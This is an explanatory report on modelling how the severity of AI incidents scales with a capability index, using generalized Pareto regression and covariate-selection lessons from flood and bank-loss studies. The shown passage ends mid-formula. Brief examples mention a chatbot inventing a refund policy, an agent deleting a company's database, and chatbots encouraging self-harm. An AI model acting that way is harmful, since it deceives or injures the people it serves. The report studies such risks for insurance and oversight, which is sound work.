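# Choosing a capability index for modeling how AI incident severity scales

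## What does it mean to make AI incident severity depend on a capability index?

An AI incident is an event in which the use or failure of an AI system harms someone. For example, a chatbot gives a customer false information about a refund, a driverless car hits a cyclist, or an agent (a system that plans and acts with little supervision) deletes a company's database. Most incidents do little damage, but insurers, regulators and developers want to know how likely the rare, very damaging ones are. Few of these have been recorded, so estimating their likelihood requires a statistical model that extrapolates from moderately bad incidents to much worse ones. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that covers this kind of extrapolation, and it has mainly been applied to floods, storms and financial losses.

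The simplest model is stationary, which means it treats severity (how much harm one incident does) as a draw from a distribution that never changes. This is convenient because every past incident then counts fully as evidence about next year, but it is doubtful for AI because next year's incidents will involve different systems. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, put the doubling time for the length of task that coding agents can complete unaided at roughly four months, so that length would double three times during a one-year insurance policy. They conclude that models of past losses will lag behind the changing risk. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the 20 November update from the evaluation organisation METR, also report fast gains, but they find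 that the gains are becoming harder to measure, which is a problem for any model built on those measurements.

The worry comes from hydrology. Engineers had long sized dams and drains by assuming that river flows vary within fixed limits. In 2008 the hydrologist P. C. D. Milly and six colleagues declared in *Science* that "stationarity is dead", because climate change was moving those limits. Critics replied that a model whose parameters change over time has more of them to estimate, which makes each estimate less precise. *On Critiques of 'Stationarity is Dead'* (Milly, Betancourt and colleagues, 2015) agreed, but added that nobody should expect to find the trends from the historical record without help from theory, and that the field had not yet found a suitable successor to the old assumption.

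The alternative to a fixed distribution is a non-stationary model, whose parameters change over time or with a measured variable, called a covariate. For AI incidents, the natural covariates are measures of what the systems can do or how people use them. Here we call any such measure a "capability index".

### The tail above a threshold

Severity can be measured as an amount of money, a number of people harmed, or a rating on an ordered scale. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), an analysis of the MIT AI Incident Tracker, treats that database's severity values as ordinal, meaning that a higher rating indicates more harm, but not by any fixed amount. The model below works only with amounts, so the examples use dollars.

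Choose a high threshold u, say $1 million, and call every incident above it an exceedance. A theorem from the 1970s, which *Extrapolating into the Extremes with Minimum Distance Estimation* (2025) restates compactly, gives conditions under which the overshoots beyond a sufficiently high threshold approximately follow one family of curves, whatever the distribution looks like lower down. This family is the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD). The chance that an exceedance goes on to pass some larger amount y is

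P(Y > y | Y > u) = (1 + ξ(y − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ is an amount of money that sets the typical size of an overshoot. Doubling σ doubles every percentile of the overshoot. The shape ξ has no unit and sets how slowly the chance of a larger loss falls as the loss grows. When ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, and far above the threshold the chance of an overshoot larger than y falls roughly as y^(−1/ξ). A loss ten times as large is then about a hundred times as rare if ξ = 0.5, but only about thirteen times as rare if ξ = 0.9. When ξ is negative, there is a largest possible loss.

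Heavy tails also make the average and variance less reliable as summaries. The average overshoot is σ/(1 − ξ) when ξ is below 1 and infinite otherwise, and the variance is finite only when ξ is below 0.5. In the later example, ξ is exactly 0.5, so the average overshoot is 2σ but the variance is infinite, and an average over a few dozen incidents will change sharply whenever a large one occurs.

### Letting the scale move with an index

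To make severity depend on an index x, one replaces the constant σ by a function of x. Das (2025), in *Predicting Stock Market Crash with Bayesian Generalised Pareto Regression*, uses the standard form, with market volatility in the place that a capability index would take here:

log σ(x) = β0 + β1·x

The analyst pairs each incident's loss with the index value of the system involved, then looks for the β0, β1 and ξ that make the observed losses most probable. The logarithm on the left keeps σ positive and means that each additional unit of x multiplies σ by e^β1. If β1 is zero, the model reduces to the stationary one. A negative β1 would mean that exceedances get smaller as the index rises, which is plausible because a more capable system may also make fewer gross mistakes.

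A fitted scale depends on the threshold used to estimate it. If the GPD holds above u, it also holds above any higher threshold, with the same shape but a different scale. *A sub-asymptotic model for bivariate threshold exceedances* (2026) gives the new scale as σ + ξv when the threshold goes up by v. With ξ = 0.5 and σ = $1 million, moving the threshold from $1 million to $3 million doubles σ even though the distribution of losses is the same. Two studies of AI losses with different reporting thresholds could therefore find different scales for the same tail. Because ξv is added to σ rather than multiplied by it, the log-linear form can hold exactly at only one threshold (unless ξ or β1 is zero), so it is best to treat it as a convenient approximation.

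The units of the index, by contrast, hardly matter. Suppose x is the length of task that a system can complete. If x is measured in minutes instead of hours, its values are sixty times larger, the fitted β1 is sixty times smaller, and every predicted σ is the same. Adding a constant to the index changes only β0. Das, however, fits the model with a prior, a distribution chosen before fitting that pulls the coefficients towards zero. A prior of fixed width pulls harder on a large coefficient than on a small one, so the fit depends on the units unless the analyst standardises the index or rescales the prior to match.

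Taking the logarithm of the index changes what the model implies about the world. If the formula uses x itself, each additional unit multiplies the scale by the same factor, whereas if it uses log x, each *doubling* of x does. Suppose the scale is twice as large for incidents from systems with a two-hour task length as for incidents from systems with a one-hour length. Both versions fit these observations perfectly. But for a system with a sixteen-hour task length, the logarithmic version predicts a scale 16 times that of the one-hour systems, while the unlogged version predicts one 32,768 times as large.

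Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that there is no single right way to measure capability because AI has no interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. If Lewis is right, we cannot choose the index's transformation from the index alone. We the have to use data on losses or an argument about how harm comes about, and with few losses the choice will depend mostly on that argument.

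### Scale or shape

The shape ξ can also depend on the index x, either along with the scale or instead of it, and this choice greatly affects the model's estimates for the events that people worry about most. To compare the effects of scale and shape, we can start with a threshold of $1 million, a scale of $1 million and a shape of 0.5, then either double the scale or raise the shape to 0.7.

| Share of exceedances that pass | σ = $1 million, ξ = 0.5 | σ = $2 million, ξ = 0.5 | σ = $1 million, ξ = 0.7 |
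|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 44% | 64% | 47% |
| $11 million | 2.8% | 8.2% | 5.1% |
| $101 million | 0.04% | 0.15% | 0.23% |
| $1,001 million | 0.0004% | 0.0016% | 0.0086% |

In the first column, the probability of a loss above $101 million is (1 + 0.5 × 100)^(−2), or one in 2,601. Doubling the scale σ makes such a loss almost four times as likely. For larger losses the multiplier approaches 2^(1/ξ), which is 4 when ξ is 0.5, but never exceeds it. The change in shape makes a loss above $101 million about six times as likely and one above $1 billion more than twenty times as likely, and its multiplier grows without limit as losses get larger.

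Near the threshold, where most of the data are, doubling the scale has a larger effect than raising the shape. Out of a hundred exceedances, the expected number above $2 million is 44 under the original model. Doubling the scale increases it to 64, a difference an analyst has a fair chance of detecting. Raising the shape increases it only to 47, and increases the expected number above $11 million from three to about five. Chance alone often produces differences that small, so a small sample provides the least information about the shape, which is the parameter that matters most for catastrophes.

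Statisticians with far better records have had the same difficulty. In *A penalised piecewise-linear model for non-stationary extreme value analysis*, Barlow, Mackay and colleagues (2022) allow both parameters to vary with a covariate. They judge that one can generally identify the covariate's effect on the scale, but that its effect on the shape is "most problematic", and they find a constant shape often sufficient. Das keeps a single shape parameter ξ for all observations for a similar reason, because a model in which both parameters vary may be too flexible for the data to constrain.

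For AI incidents, it is therefore sensible to start by letting the scale depend on capability. But a scale-only model assumes that rising capability stretches the tail without thickening it. If the shape parameter ξ is also rising, the fitted scale will probably absorb some of that change, and the model will then understate the chance of the very largest losses. A goodness-of-fit test on a few dozen incidents is unlikely to detect this error. Analysts can at least rerun the forecast with several values of ξ and report how much the result changes.

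### How bad and how often

A forecast of large losses also needs the number of incidents. If λ is the expected number of exceedances in a year, the expected number of losses above y is λ times the GPD probability. Either factor may depend on covariates, and the two may depend on different ones. *An extreme value approach for modeling Operational Risk losses depending on covariates* (Chavez-Demoulin, Embrechts and Hofert, 2016) models bank losses this way, with one part for the rate at which losses occur and a non-stationary GPD for their size.

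It matters to separate incident frequency from severity because they can move in opposite directions. Trout and colleagues estimate that a composite index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. They warn that the data are too noisy and cover too short a time for strong conclusions. They also think the worst losses grew, from an airline chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 to a 2025 lawsuit over false statements in Google's AI search feature, which concerns tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts. They take this as a sign that the tail of the loss distribution is thickening.

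Record losses would grow if ξ rose, but they would also grow if σ rose or if incidents became more frequent without becoming more severe, since more draws from the same distribution tend to produce a larger maximum. With the first set of parameters in the table, one exceedance in ten is expected to be above about $5.3 million, and one in a hundred above $19 million. If the yearly count of exceedances went from ten to a hundred, the typical record for the year would therefore more than triple, even though individual incidents were no more severe. Telling these explanations apart requires data on the sizes of ordinary exceedances as well as the largest cases.

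Incident counts alone can miss a possible rise in severity, as data on automated vehicles show. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) finds no trend in the monthly number of automated vehicle incidents, but a slight rise when each incident is weighted by its severity rating. The rise is statistically marginal (p = 0.078), and a handful of cases could account for it, since 96% of the incidents had one of the mildest ratings and only three were rated "Substantial".

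### Five candidates and three tests

Five indices are plausible choices for x.

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model.

*Combined benchmark scores* pool a model's results on many tests into one number, as the research group Epoch AI does in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes human experts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* derives it by fitting a curve of success against task length for each agent.

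The *autonomy level* describes how far a system may act without a person's approval, and with what permissions.

*Deployment scale* is the amount of use that a system gets, in users, tasks or miles driven.

Autonomy and deployment scale describe how a model is used rather than how capable it is. A model that drafts emails for one firm and moves money for another has the same training compute in both places but very different opportunities to do damage. Deployment scale is also close to what statisticians call exposure, the amount of use in which incidents could occur, so it most obviously belongs in the rate λ rather than in the severity.

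Measurability and comparability help to choose among the candidate indices. An index is *measurable* if someone can estimate its value, with an error of known size, for the particular system behind each incident as it stood at the time. A figure for the year's best model is not enough if the incident involved an older or cheaper one. An index is *comparable* if the same value means the same thing across developers and years. Otherwise, β1 mixes changes in the systems with changes in how the index measures them.

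The remaining test is whether the index has a *link to the causes of harm*. A change in the index should alter something that makes an incident worse, not merely happen alongside it. *Bayesian Spatiotemporal Nonstationary Model Quantifies Robust Increases in Daily Extreme Rainfall* (Lu, Lee and Doss-Gollin, 2025) similarly recommends choosing rainfall covariates based on a physical understanding of what produces the extremes. For projections, it also recommends covariates whose future values can be credibly simulated. An insurer pricing next year's policies needs this too, because forecasting σ requires forecasting x.

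The calendar date shows why this last test is necessary. Everyone can measure it, it means the same thing at every company, and it will fit losses well if they have grown over time. But a model that uses the date as its index also predicts that a spam filter unchanged since 2015 does more harm per incident each year.

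## How have hydrology and finance chosen covariates for extreme events?

In hydrology, too, most non-stationary flood models use time as their only covariate, even though time itself has no physical influence on flooding (Faulkner, Longfield and colleagues, 2024, *Modelling non-stationary flood frequency in England and Wales using physical covariates*). Several research groups have compared the date with weather measurements as covariates, and others have run similar comparisons for bank losses and data breaches. The best covariate depended partly on the rule used to choose it, so this section explains the rules first.

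### Scoring rival models

Goodness of fit alone cannot settle the matter. Adding a covariate never makes the best available fit worse, because the fitting procedure can always set the new coefficient to zero, and even a column of random numbers will usually improve the fit a little. Researchers therefore charge a model for each parameter it uses. The two most common charges are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Wong, Torline and Zhang (2020), in *Evidence for increasing frequency of extreme coastal sea levels*, write as

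AIC = 2k + 2·NLL

BIC = k·ln(N) + 2·NLL

Lower scores are better. Here k is the number of estimated parameters, N is the number of observations, and NLL is the negative log-likelihood, which gets smaller as the model makes the observed data more probable.

Suppose an analyst has 50 exceedances and is deciding whether to let the scale depend on a covariate, which adds one parameter. AIC improves if the larger model makes the data at least 2.7 times as probable. BIC improves only if it makes them at least √50, or about seven, times as probable, and this required ratio grows with the square root of the sample size. Each criterion applies the same penalty whichever covariate is added, so if one model lets the scale depend on rainfall and another on temperature, both criteria rank the models by likelihood alone. The penalty affects whether to use a covariate and how many to use.

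In out-of-sample scoring, the analyst fits each model to part of the record and then checks how well it predicts the rest, for example by computing the probability it assigns to the unseen observations. This method needs no explicit penalty, because a covariate that fitted by luck will tend to predict badly. The drawback is that it leaves less data for fitting, which is a problem when the events are rare.

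### Rainfall against the date

Chen, Papadikis and Jun (2021), in *An investigation on the non-stationarity of flood frequency across the UK*, tried nine covariates on the records of 158 river gauges. Very few gauges showed a trend over time, and measures of rainfall gave the best models at the vast majority of them. Two indices of atmospheric circulation over the Atlantic were also closely related to floods at some gauges, but worked better with another covariate than alone. At 70% of the gauges, a model with several covariates beat any model with only one.

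Faulkner and colleagues ran a larger comparison, using 375 gauges in England and Wales with a median record of 48 years. They modelled each year's largest flow with the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution, the GPD's counterpart for yearly maxima. It has a scale and a shape, plus a location parameter that sets where the distribution is centred. The candidate covariates were annual, autumn and winter rainfall, four seasonal circulation indices, and time. They combined these into 88 models per gauge and used BIC to select the best.

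Before fitting, they removed the linear trend from every weather covariate, so that rainfall would not be selected merely because it had risen over the same decades as the floods. It had to explain why floods were larger in some years than in others. The best model used a weather covariate without time at 61% of gauges, a weather covariate combined with time at 36%, and time alone at 1%. A stationary model was best at the remaining 2%. The typical improvement in BIC over the stationary model was almost 15 for models with a weather covariate and less than 5 for models with only the date.

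The date still added information at 36% of the gauges. At most of these, putting the trend back into rainfall did not make the date redundant. Something else that affects floods was also changing, and the date was a proxy for it.

Annual rainfall is closer to a marker of a wet year than a cause of the flood it is paired with, since some of the year's rain fell after the flood peaked. A more direct measure, such as the year's heaviest rainfall, was available, but Faulkner and colleagues deliberately left it out. Using it to forecast floods would require forecasting extreme rainfall, which is the same kind of problem.

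### When nobody knows next year's value

Rainfall has a practical drawback that the date lacks: nobody knows how much will fall next year. A model with rainfall in it gives a different flood estimate for each possible amount, and an engineer who has to choose the height of a wall needs one number. Faulkner and colleagues get it by averaging over the covariate:

F(y) = ∫ F(y | x) f(x) dx

F(y | x) is the probability that the year's largest flow is below y when the covariate equals x, and f(x) is the distribution of the covariate over the period of interest. They call a flow taken from the averaged distribution an "integrated flow estimate".

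The same averaging applies to money losses, and it gives a different result from using a single middle value of the covariate. Suppose next year's index is equally likely to imply a scale of $1 million or $2 million, with a shape of 0.5 either way. The chance that an exceedance passes $101 million is 0.038% in the first case and 0.148% in the second, for an average of 0.093%. Because the index acts on the logarithm of the scale, using the midpoint of the two index values gives a scale of $1.41 million and a chance of 0.076%. That is about a fifth too low, and the gap grows as the forecast of the index becomes less certain.

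For the rivers, the averaged estimates were typically close to the stationary ones. However, the ratio between the two ranged from 0.54 to nearly 7 for the flow with a 1% chance of being exceeded in a year. At one gauge on the River Leven, the chance of matching the record flood at least once in 48 years was 38% under the stationary model and just under 80% under the non-stationary model, which had much wider confidence limits.

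These calculations average over measured rainfall. Faulkner and colleagues are wary of using projected rainfall instead, because that is valid only if rainfall accounts for every reason floods are changing. A warmer climate also alters storm tracks and the intensity of short downpours, which an annual rainfall total does not capture.

### How the scoring rule can change the winner

Wong and colleagues give the clearest example of a result that depends on the selection rule. They used 36 tide gauges on the East and Gulf Coasts of the United States and four covariates: time, global mean temperature, global mean sea level, and the winter North Atlantic Oscillation (an index of air pressure). They fitted models to both yearly maxima and exceedances of a high threshold, and scored every model in four ways.

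Under the raw likelihood, which doesn't penalize extra parameters, some non-stationary model came first at every gauge. For yearly maxima, temperature most often ranked first on short records under both the raw likelihood and AIC, while first place on longer records was split between sea level and the air-pressure index. Under BIC, the stationary model came first for both yearly maxima and exceedances. The fourth score combines the likelihood with a prior that the team built from fits at 27 tide gauges, so it penalizes parameter values that would be unusual on other coasts. Under that score, temperature did best overall and the stationary model no longer came first.

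The paper concludes that a non-stationary model fits better at every site. This holds for the fourth score, which the team preferred, but not for BIC. The margins were also sometimes tiny. At the Chesapeake Bay Bridge Tunnel, all the models for yearly maxima had AIC values between 549.79 and 550.42, too close to justify choosing one. Yet the choice of model greatly affected the projections. For Key West in 2050, the best-scoring model put the water level that storms and tides reach about once in 50 years at roughly 950 mm, but the candidate models' projections spanned 920 mm. Wong and colleagues mention averaging the models as an alternative to picking one.

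### Predictions on data the model has not seen

A covariate can score best on AIC or BIC and still forecast poorly, because both criteria use the same data used to fit the model. *Using climate information as covariates to improve nonstationary flood frequency analysis* (Anzolin, Chaffe and colleagues, 2023) therefore tested five covariates on 379 Brazilian flood records by scoring predictions outside the training period. The covariates were annual temperature, the El Niño cycle, annual rainfall, the year's heaviest rainfall and the year's highest soil moisture. The rainfall measures predicted best.

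They found that a non-stationary model was preferable where floods correlated significantly with the covariate in both the training period and the full record. A forecaster has only the training period, and can't know in advance whether a correlation that looks convincing today will still appear in the record ten years from now.

The evidence is less encouraging for trends over time. Anzolin, de Oliveira and colleagues (2024), in *Nonstationary frequency analysis of extreme precipitation*, fitted models to the first 30 years of 358 of their rainfall records from southern Brazil and tested them on the later years. A statistically significant trend was not enough to justify a non-stationary model. The stationary model had more support unless the data also gave a precise estimate of the parameter that changed over time.

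Luke and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting nonstationary flood frequencies*, ran a similar test on 1,250 American river records and favoured "updated stationarity". In this approach, the analyst uses the trend to bring the distribution up to date, then holds the distribution fixed instead of extending the trend into the future. So a covariate may be useful for describing present conditions even if nobody should extrapolate it.

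### Bank losses and data breaches

Banks call the cost of fraud, lawsuits, processing errors and failed systems operational losses. These resemble AI incidents more than floods do, since people and organisations cause them and their sizes vary enormously. Hambuckers, Groll and Kneib, in *Understanding the Economic Determinants of the Severity of Operational Losses* (2018), studied 10,217 large losses at the Italian bank UniCredit between 2005 and 2014. They fitted a GPD whose scale and shape could both depend on the type of loss and on 20 economic indicators.

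Ordinary significance tests were nearly useless for choosing among the indicators. In the model with all 20, 42 of 54 parameters were significant at the 5% level. Hambuckers and colleagues also added five series of random numbers to both the scale and shape equations, and repeated this 500 times. At least one random series was significant in 67% of the runs, compared with the roughly 40% expected from ten independent tests.

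They used a penalty called the LASSO instead. It subtracts from the log-likelihood an amount proportional to the absolute size of the coefficients, which shrinks weak ones to exactly zero and drops those covariates. The scale and the shape had separate penalties, and they used BIC to set the strength of both. Only a few indicators remained in the model. Faster economic growth in the EU was associated with a larger scale, while lower Italian unemployment and higher expected stock market volatility were associated with a heavier tail. The explanation for the growth result is that transactions get bigger in a boom, so more money can be lost when one goes wrong.

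Another surviving indicator, leverage (borrowing relative to the bank's own capital), had the opposite sign from the one Hambuckers and colleagues expected. Higher leverage usually means more risk, but here it came before quarters with a lighter tail. They suggest that a highly leveraged bank is about to cut back. That may be right, but an explanation devised after seeing the sign is weak evidence, since the opposite sign could have been explained too.

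Here too, the best model depended on the scoring rule. A very large model scored best on likelihood, a smaller one on AIC, and one with no economic indicators on BIC. The team's preferred model did best when they left out one quarter at a time and predicted its losses from the others. This test is less demanding than the Brazilian ones, because the team had selected the indicators using every quarter and the training data included quarters later than the one being predicted. The sample is also effectively smaller than 10,217 losses, because all losses in a quarter share the same economic conditions, which leaves only 38 readings of economic growth.

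During the financial crisis, a model that let only the scale vary could have shown severity falling just as the far tail grew heavier. Between mid-2008 and mid-2009, the estimated scale fell sharply while the shape rose. Over the crisis years as a whole, the estimated 99th percentile of losses was on average 12% to 27% higher with economic indicators in the model than without them, for every type of loss except external fraud.

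Farkas, Lopez and Thomas (2021), in *Cyber claim analysis using Generalized Pareto regression trees with applications to insurance*, used regression trees to model the severity of data breaches, with the number of records exposed as a stand-in for cost. The method finds the yes-or-no question about a breach, such as whether the victim was a hospital, that most improves the fit when each side of the split gets its own GPD. It then splits each side again, and a pruning step removes splits that improve the fit too little.

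A single GPD fitted to the 1,000 largest breaches had a shape of 2.16. The tree split the breaches into three groups with shapes of 1.43, 1.72 and 3.26, and AIC fell from 4,249 to 4,072. The single estimate blended the three groups and described none of them well. Every group has an infinite mean because its shape is above 1, but 82% of the breaches are in the two groups with lighter tails.

The two variables behind the split were the type of organisation and who had reported the breach. Breaches reported by the media averaged 16 million records, against 84,000 for those from the federal register of health-care breaches, no doubt partly because journalists write about the big ones. The source of a report improves the fit and may well predict the size of the next entry in the database, but it does not make a breach worse. A covariate can therefore pass a statistical test because it reflects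 how people collect the data.

### Why effects on the shape are hardest to estimate

The estimated shape depends mostly on the few largest observations, so it is imprecise. With n exceedances, its standard error is about (1 + ξ)/√n, and the standard error of log σ is about √(2(1 + ξ)/n). Suppose an analyst compares 50 exceedances from low-index systems with 50 from high-index ones. If the scale doubles between the groups, log σ differs by 0.69 with a standard error of 0.35, so the change is barely detectable. If the shape instead rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the standard error of the difference is 0.32, larger than the 0.2 change. Detecting that rise equally well would take about 500 exceedances in each group.

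Errors in the two parameters also tend to offset each other. If a sample happens to contain no very large losses, the fit usually underestimates the shape and overestimates the scale. The curve still matches the bulk of the data and is wrong only in the far tail.

Hambuckers and colleagues measured the difficulty with simulated losses, so they knew which covariates mattered. In their basic set-up, with 1,000 to 4,000 losses per sample, their method always found the covariates that affected the scale. It found those that affected the shape between 46.5% and 99.8% of the time, depending on the sample size and the number of irrelevant candidates. The simulated effects on the shape were smaller, so this comparison slightly overstates how much harder its covariates are to find. But when the covariates drifted over time, as economic series do, even 4,000 losses were often too few.

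Models fitted to less data may also show shape effects that are not real. In Wong and colleagues' threshold models, gauges with shorter records were more likely to end up with a model in which everything varied, including the shape, although one would expect short records to support only simple models. They took this as a sign that longer records help to rule out bad models, and they kept the shape fixed in their projections. Faulkner and colleagues fixed it from the outset. As noted earlier, Barlow and colleagues had doubts about shape effects even with 5,388 storm peaks.

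### Does a covariate add more uncertainty than it removes?

Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015), in *Stationarity is undead*, think that many non-stationary models are not worth using. They reworked three published case studies of American rivers and added confidence intervals that account for the models' extra parameters. They mainly object to analysts finding the form of the model by trying things on the data, because uncertainty about the form then adds to uncertainty about the parameters. The resulting estimates of extreme floods may be no more accurate or credible than the stationary ones. Unless a well-defined mechanism drives the change, they would keep the stationary model and report its uncertainty properly.

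One reply is that the stationary model's interval is narrower only because the model assumes that nothing is changing. If that assumption is false, the interval is in the wrong place, and more data will narrow it without moving it to where it should be. The US Geological Survey's *Nonstationary Flood Frequency Analysis Using Regression in the North-Central United States* explains that estimates that are too high lead to needless spending, while estimates that are too low endanger the public.

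The two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015), in *Climate is changing, everything is flowing, stationarity is immortal*, defend stationarity but would use a non-stationary model where the history of the driver is known, such as the share of a river basin that has been built over. The covariates that did well in Britain and Brazil were measures of rainfall, whose connection with floods was already known. The objection is strongest against a trend or covariate chosen because it fitted, and much weaker against a covariate with a known mechanism, though the analyst still has to report the wider interval.

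### What carries over to AI

The causal reason for choosing a covariate should come before how well it fits. Healy, Prosdocimi and Antoniano-Villalobos (2025), in *Non-stationarities in extreme hourly precipitation over the Piave basin, northern Italy*, chose temperature over time to model long-term change because temperature has a physical meaning. They smoothed the temperature series into a gradual curve, which would probably fit about as well as the date, so the choice rests mostly on the physical argument. The choice of an AI capability index will often rest mostly on a causal argument too.

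A covariate's future values must also be predictable, as Lu and colleagues advised, and this can conflict with the requirement that it be a cause. Rainfall causes floods but is hard to forecast, while the date is known in advance but doesn't cause them. Faulkner and colleagues warn that a covariate chosen because it is easy to project may explain no more than the date does. Urban growth is one of the few flood covariates that meets both requirements reasonably well, because paving over land sends more water into rivers and planners can roughly predict how much building is coming.

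Finally, the gain should hold up on new data, which is the hardest criterion for AI to meet. Hydrologists could repeat their comparison of covariates at hundreds of gauges, many with half a century of records, to see whether the same one consistently performed best. AI has only one short history of incidents, so the result can't be checked against other records. Freezing the index at its latest value, as in updated stationarity, is also riskier when the index changes quickly. If task length doubles three times during a one-year policy, as Trout and colleagues' estimate implies, the frozen value will be too low by a factor of eight when the policy ends.

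The deeper difference is that AI capability, as Lewis argues, has no fixed unit like the millimetre of rain. A millimetre of rain is the same amount of water everywhere, and it was the same in 1890, when the gridded rainfall data that Faulkner and colleagues used begin. AI developers test their systems in different ways, and new tests replace old ones once systems score near the maximum, so a rise in a capability index may partly reflect a change in the tests.

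A regression tree avoids some of this trouble because it uses only the order of the index values, so it gives the same groups whether or not the analyst takes logarithms. But it cannot extrapolate. It places any system more capable than those in the record in the top group and assigns it that group's tail, no matter how much more capable the system is.

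## What incident data would the index have to explain?

AI incidents have no equivalent of the river gauge that gives flood models daily readings in the same unit. Most public knowledge of these incidents comes from news reports, and a person or a language model has to judge from those reports how much harm each incident did.

### Two databases built from news reports

Anyone can submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and human editors review them. It had 6,173 reports by May 2026 (McGregor, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, 2026). A report is a single source document, such as a news article, and several reports can describe one incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. To decide whether a system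 is implicated, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it, so deliberate misuse counts as well as malfunction. The editors do not judge whether the allegations are true.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a more automated collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service groups articles about the same event, and language models identify incidents, which caused actual harm, and hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. Another model then uses three of the articles to write a summary and assign a severity label. A severity model should leave out the hazards, since they have no loss to explain.

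By September 2026 the OECD monitor listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times the number of incidents in the other database. Some of the difference comes from duplicate entries. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched both collections for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025 in the OECD monitor. After they removed duplicates and articles about the problem in general, three individual cases remained.

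The OECD system also assigns severity labels early, because it processes events one to four days after they happen and labels each event when adding it. The cost of a cyberattack or lawsuit usually takes much longer to emerge, so the label reflects what journalists knew in the first week.

Both collections favour dramatic events that the English-language press covers, as Mengesha and colleagues point out. This matters less for a model of the tail, because the GPD can be fitted without the small incidents. Two other gaps are more serious. Companies may settle large losses quietly, and press coverage may depend on the capability that the index measures. Suppose reporters cover losses above $2 million if they involve a famous new model, but only losses above $20 million if they involve an obscure old one. The records would then make capable systems look less harmful per incident than they are.

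### How a language model rates the harm

The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds severity ratings to the AI Incident Database. It covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original method, which calls a language model twice. In the first call, the model reads the reports, summarises the incident and lists the harms. In the second, it rates each harm from that list alone, because commentary in the original articles had led to wrong ratings.

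The ratings covered ten types of harm (13 in the current version), including physical injury, financial loss, privacy infringement and damage to democratic norms. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* gives a scale from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"). Mylius does not claim that a level means the same thing across types, so a 4 for privacy need not be as bad as a 4 for physical harm. An analyst who takes each incident's highest rating across all types is therefore mixing several scales.

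Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. Human raters also disagree with each other. For MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts separately rated ten incidents on all ten harms. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several language models agreed with the experts' final consensus at least that well, though 0.31 is a low standard. The team plans to reclassify the whole database with a newer model and revised instructions. Anyone fitting a severity model should use ratings from a single version, because differences between versions could otherwise be mistaken for changes in harm.

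The choice of rating also matters. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, 96% of the 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents were rated negligible (33) or minor (39) for their impact on national security, and none had the top rating, "Severe". The three incidents with the next-highest rating, "Substantial", include allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software, but not the fatal crashes involving a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018. A model fitted to this rating would therefore be fitted to data in which the allegations rank as more severe than the fatal crashes.

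### What the harm-concentration study measured

If a few incidents accounted for most of the harm, that would be evidence of a heavy tail. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, a September 2026 study of the tracker's data, reports which harms are most "concentrated", but it uses the word to describe how unevenly 1,498 incidents are spread across the five levels for a given harm. It measures this jointly for harms that an incident caused directly, those it caused indirectly, and those that the rater inferred.

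Environmental harm ranks first, with an index of 0.4612. The index would be 0.4619 if every incident had the same rating for direct, indirect and inferred harm. Environmental harm is very close to that value because nearly all its ratings are "negligible". The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* reports only one incident with a higher rating for direct environmental damage.

Toxic or malicious content ranks last on the concentration index, at 0.3592, because its ratings are more spread out. The study also computes a separate score that increases with severity. For direct harms, that score ranks malicious content first and environmental harm last. The paper says that a high concentration index does not imply greater severity, but suggests looking more closely at the top-ranked harms when setting priorities. That suggestion is hard to justify, since the index can be high because almost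 no harm occurred.

Of the 1,498 incidents, 1,166 have a rating of 1 for direct financial harm and only ten have a rating of 5. Ratings for direct environmental harm vary so little that a regression on any capability index would have almost no variation to explain.

### Why ratings cannot go straight into a GPD

Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) requires knowing how far each loss lies above a threshold, but an ordinal scale only ranks incidents. The analyst has to choose how much harm separates the levels, and the same ratings can produce very different tails depending on that choice. Suppose the number of incidents at or above a level falls by two-thirds with each step up the scale. If each step adds the same amount of harm, the tail is exponential and the shape parameter ξ is 0. If each step doubles the harm, ξ is ln 2/ln 3, or about 0.63. If each step multiplies the harm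 by ten, ξ is about 2.1 and the average loss is infinite.

The scale also runs only from 1 to 5. A generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) fitted directly to these numbers will tend to imply an upper limit on harm, but only because the scale has one.

The severity-weighted trend in the autonomous-vehicle study uses chosen weights of 1, 3, 10 and 50 for the four severity levels, so the three "Substantial" incidents carry a sixth of the total weight. Other weights could strengthen the slight upward trend or remove it.

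Ordinal regression avoids the problem by modelling the chance of reaching each level. In its most common form, with R for the rating and x for the index,

log[P(R ≥ k) / P(R < k)] = β·x − θk

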